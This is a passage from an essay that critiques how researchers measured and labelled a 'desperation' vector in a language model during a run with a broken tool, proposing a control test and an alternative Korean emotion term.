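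The run with the broken tool is not a clean test either. The model wrote comments in its code such as "# This is getting desperate", and a vector built from stories about desperate people will respond to such text. Only a token-by-token comparison would show whether the vector's reading rose before the model began to use the word "desperate". The published curve is a running average over 2,000 tokens, which blurs the order.

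The description in primes makes the most unusual prediction, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could repeat the run with a note in the instructions that the answer doesn't matter and the model may stop whenever it likes. If the reading after 800 failures were as high as in the original run, the fourth and fifth lines of the definition would be wrong for this model, and "desperate" would look like a poor label for a reading that only tracks repetition.

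A Korean team might have described the run differently. *Taptaphada* is the discomfort of a situation that keeps things from going as they should, and the word fits a tool that returns nothing at least as well as "frustrated" does. Its curve might have stayed high from the first failed command to the last, showing one episode instead of frustration giving way to desperation. The choice of word could affect what developers do next. "Desperate" draws attention to the model's reaction, and Anthropic has accordingly suggested weakening the link between failure and desperation. *Taptaphada* draws more attention to the obstacle, which suggests repairing the tool. Anthropic reports having sometimes taken this approach too, using signs of negative affect during training to find and fix badly framed tasks.
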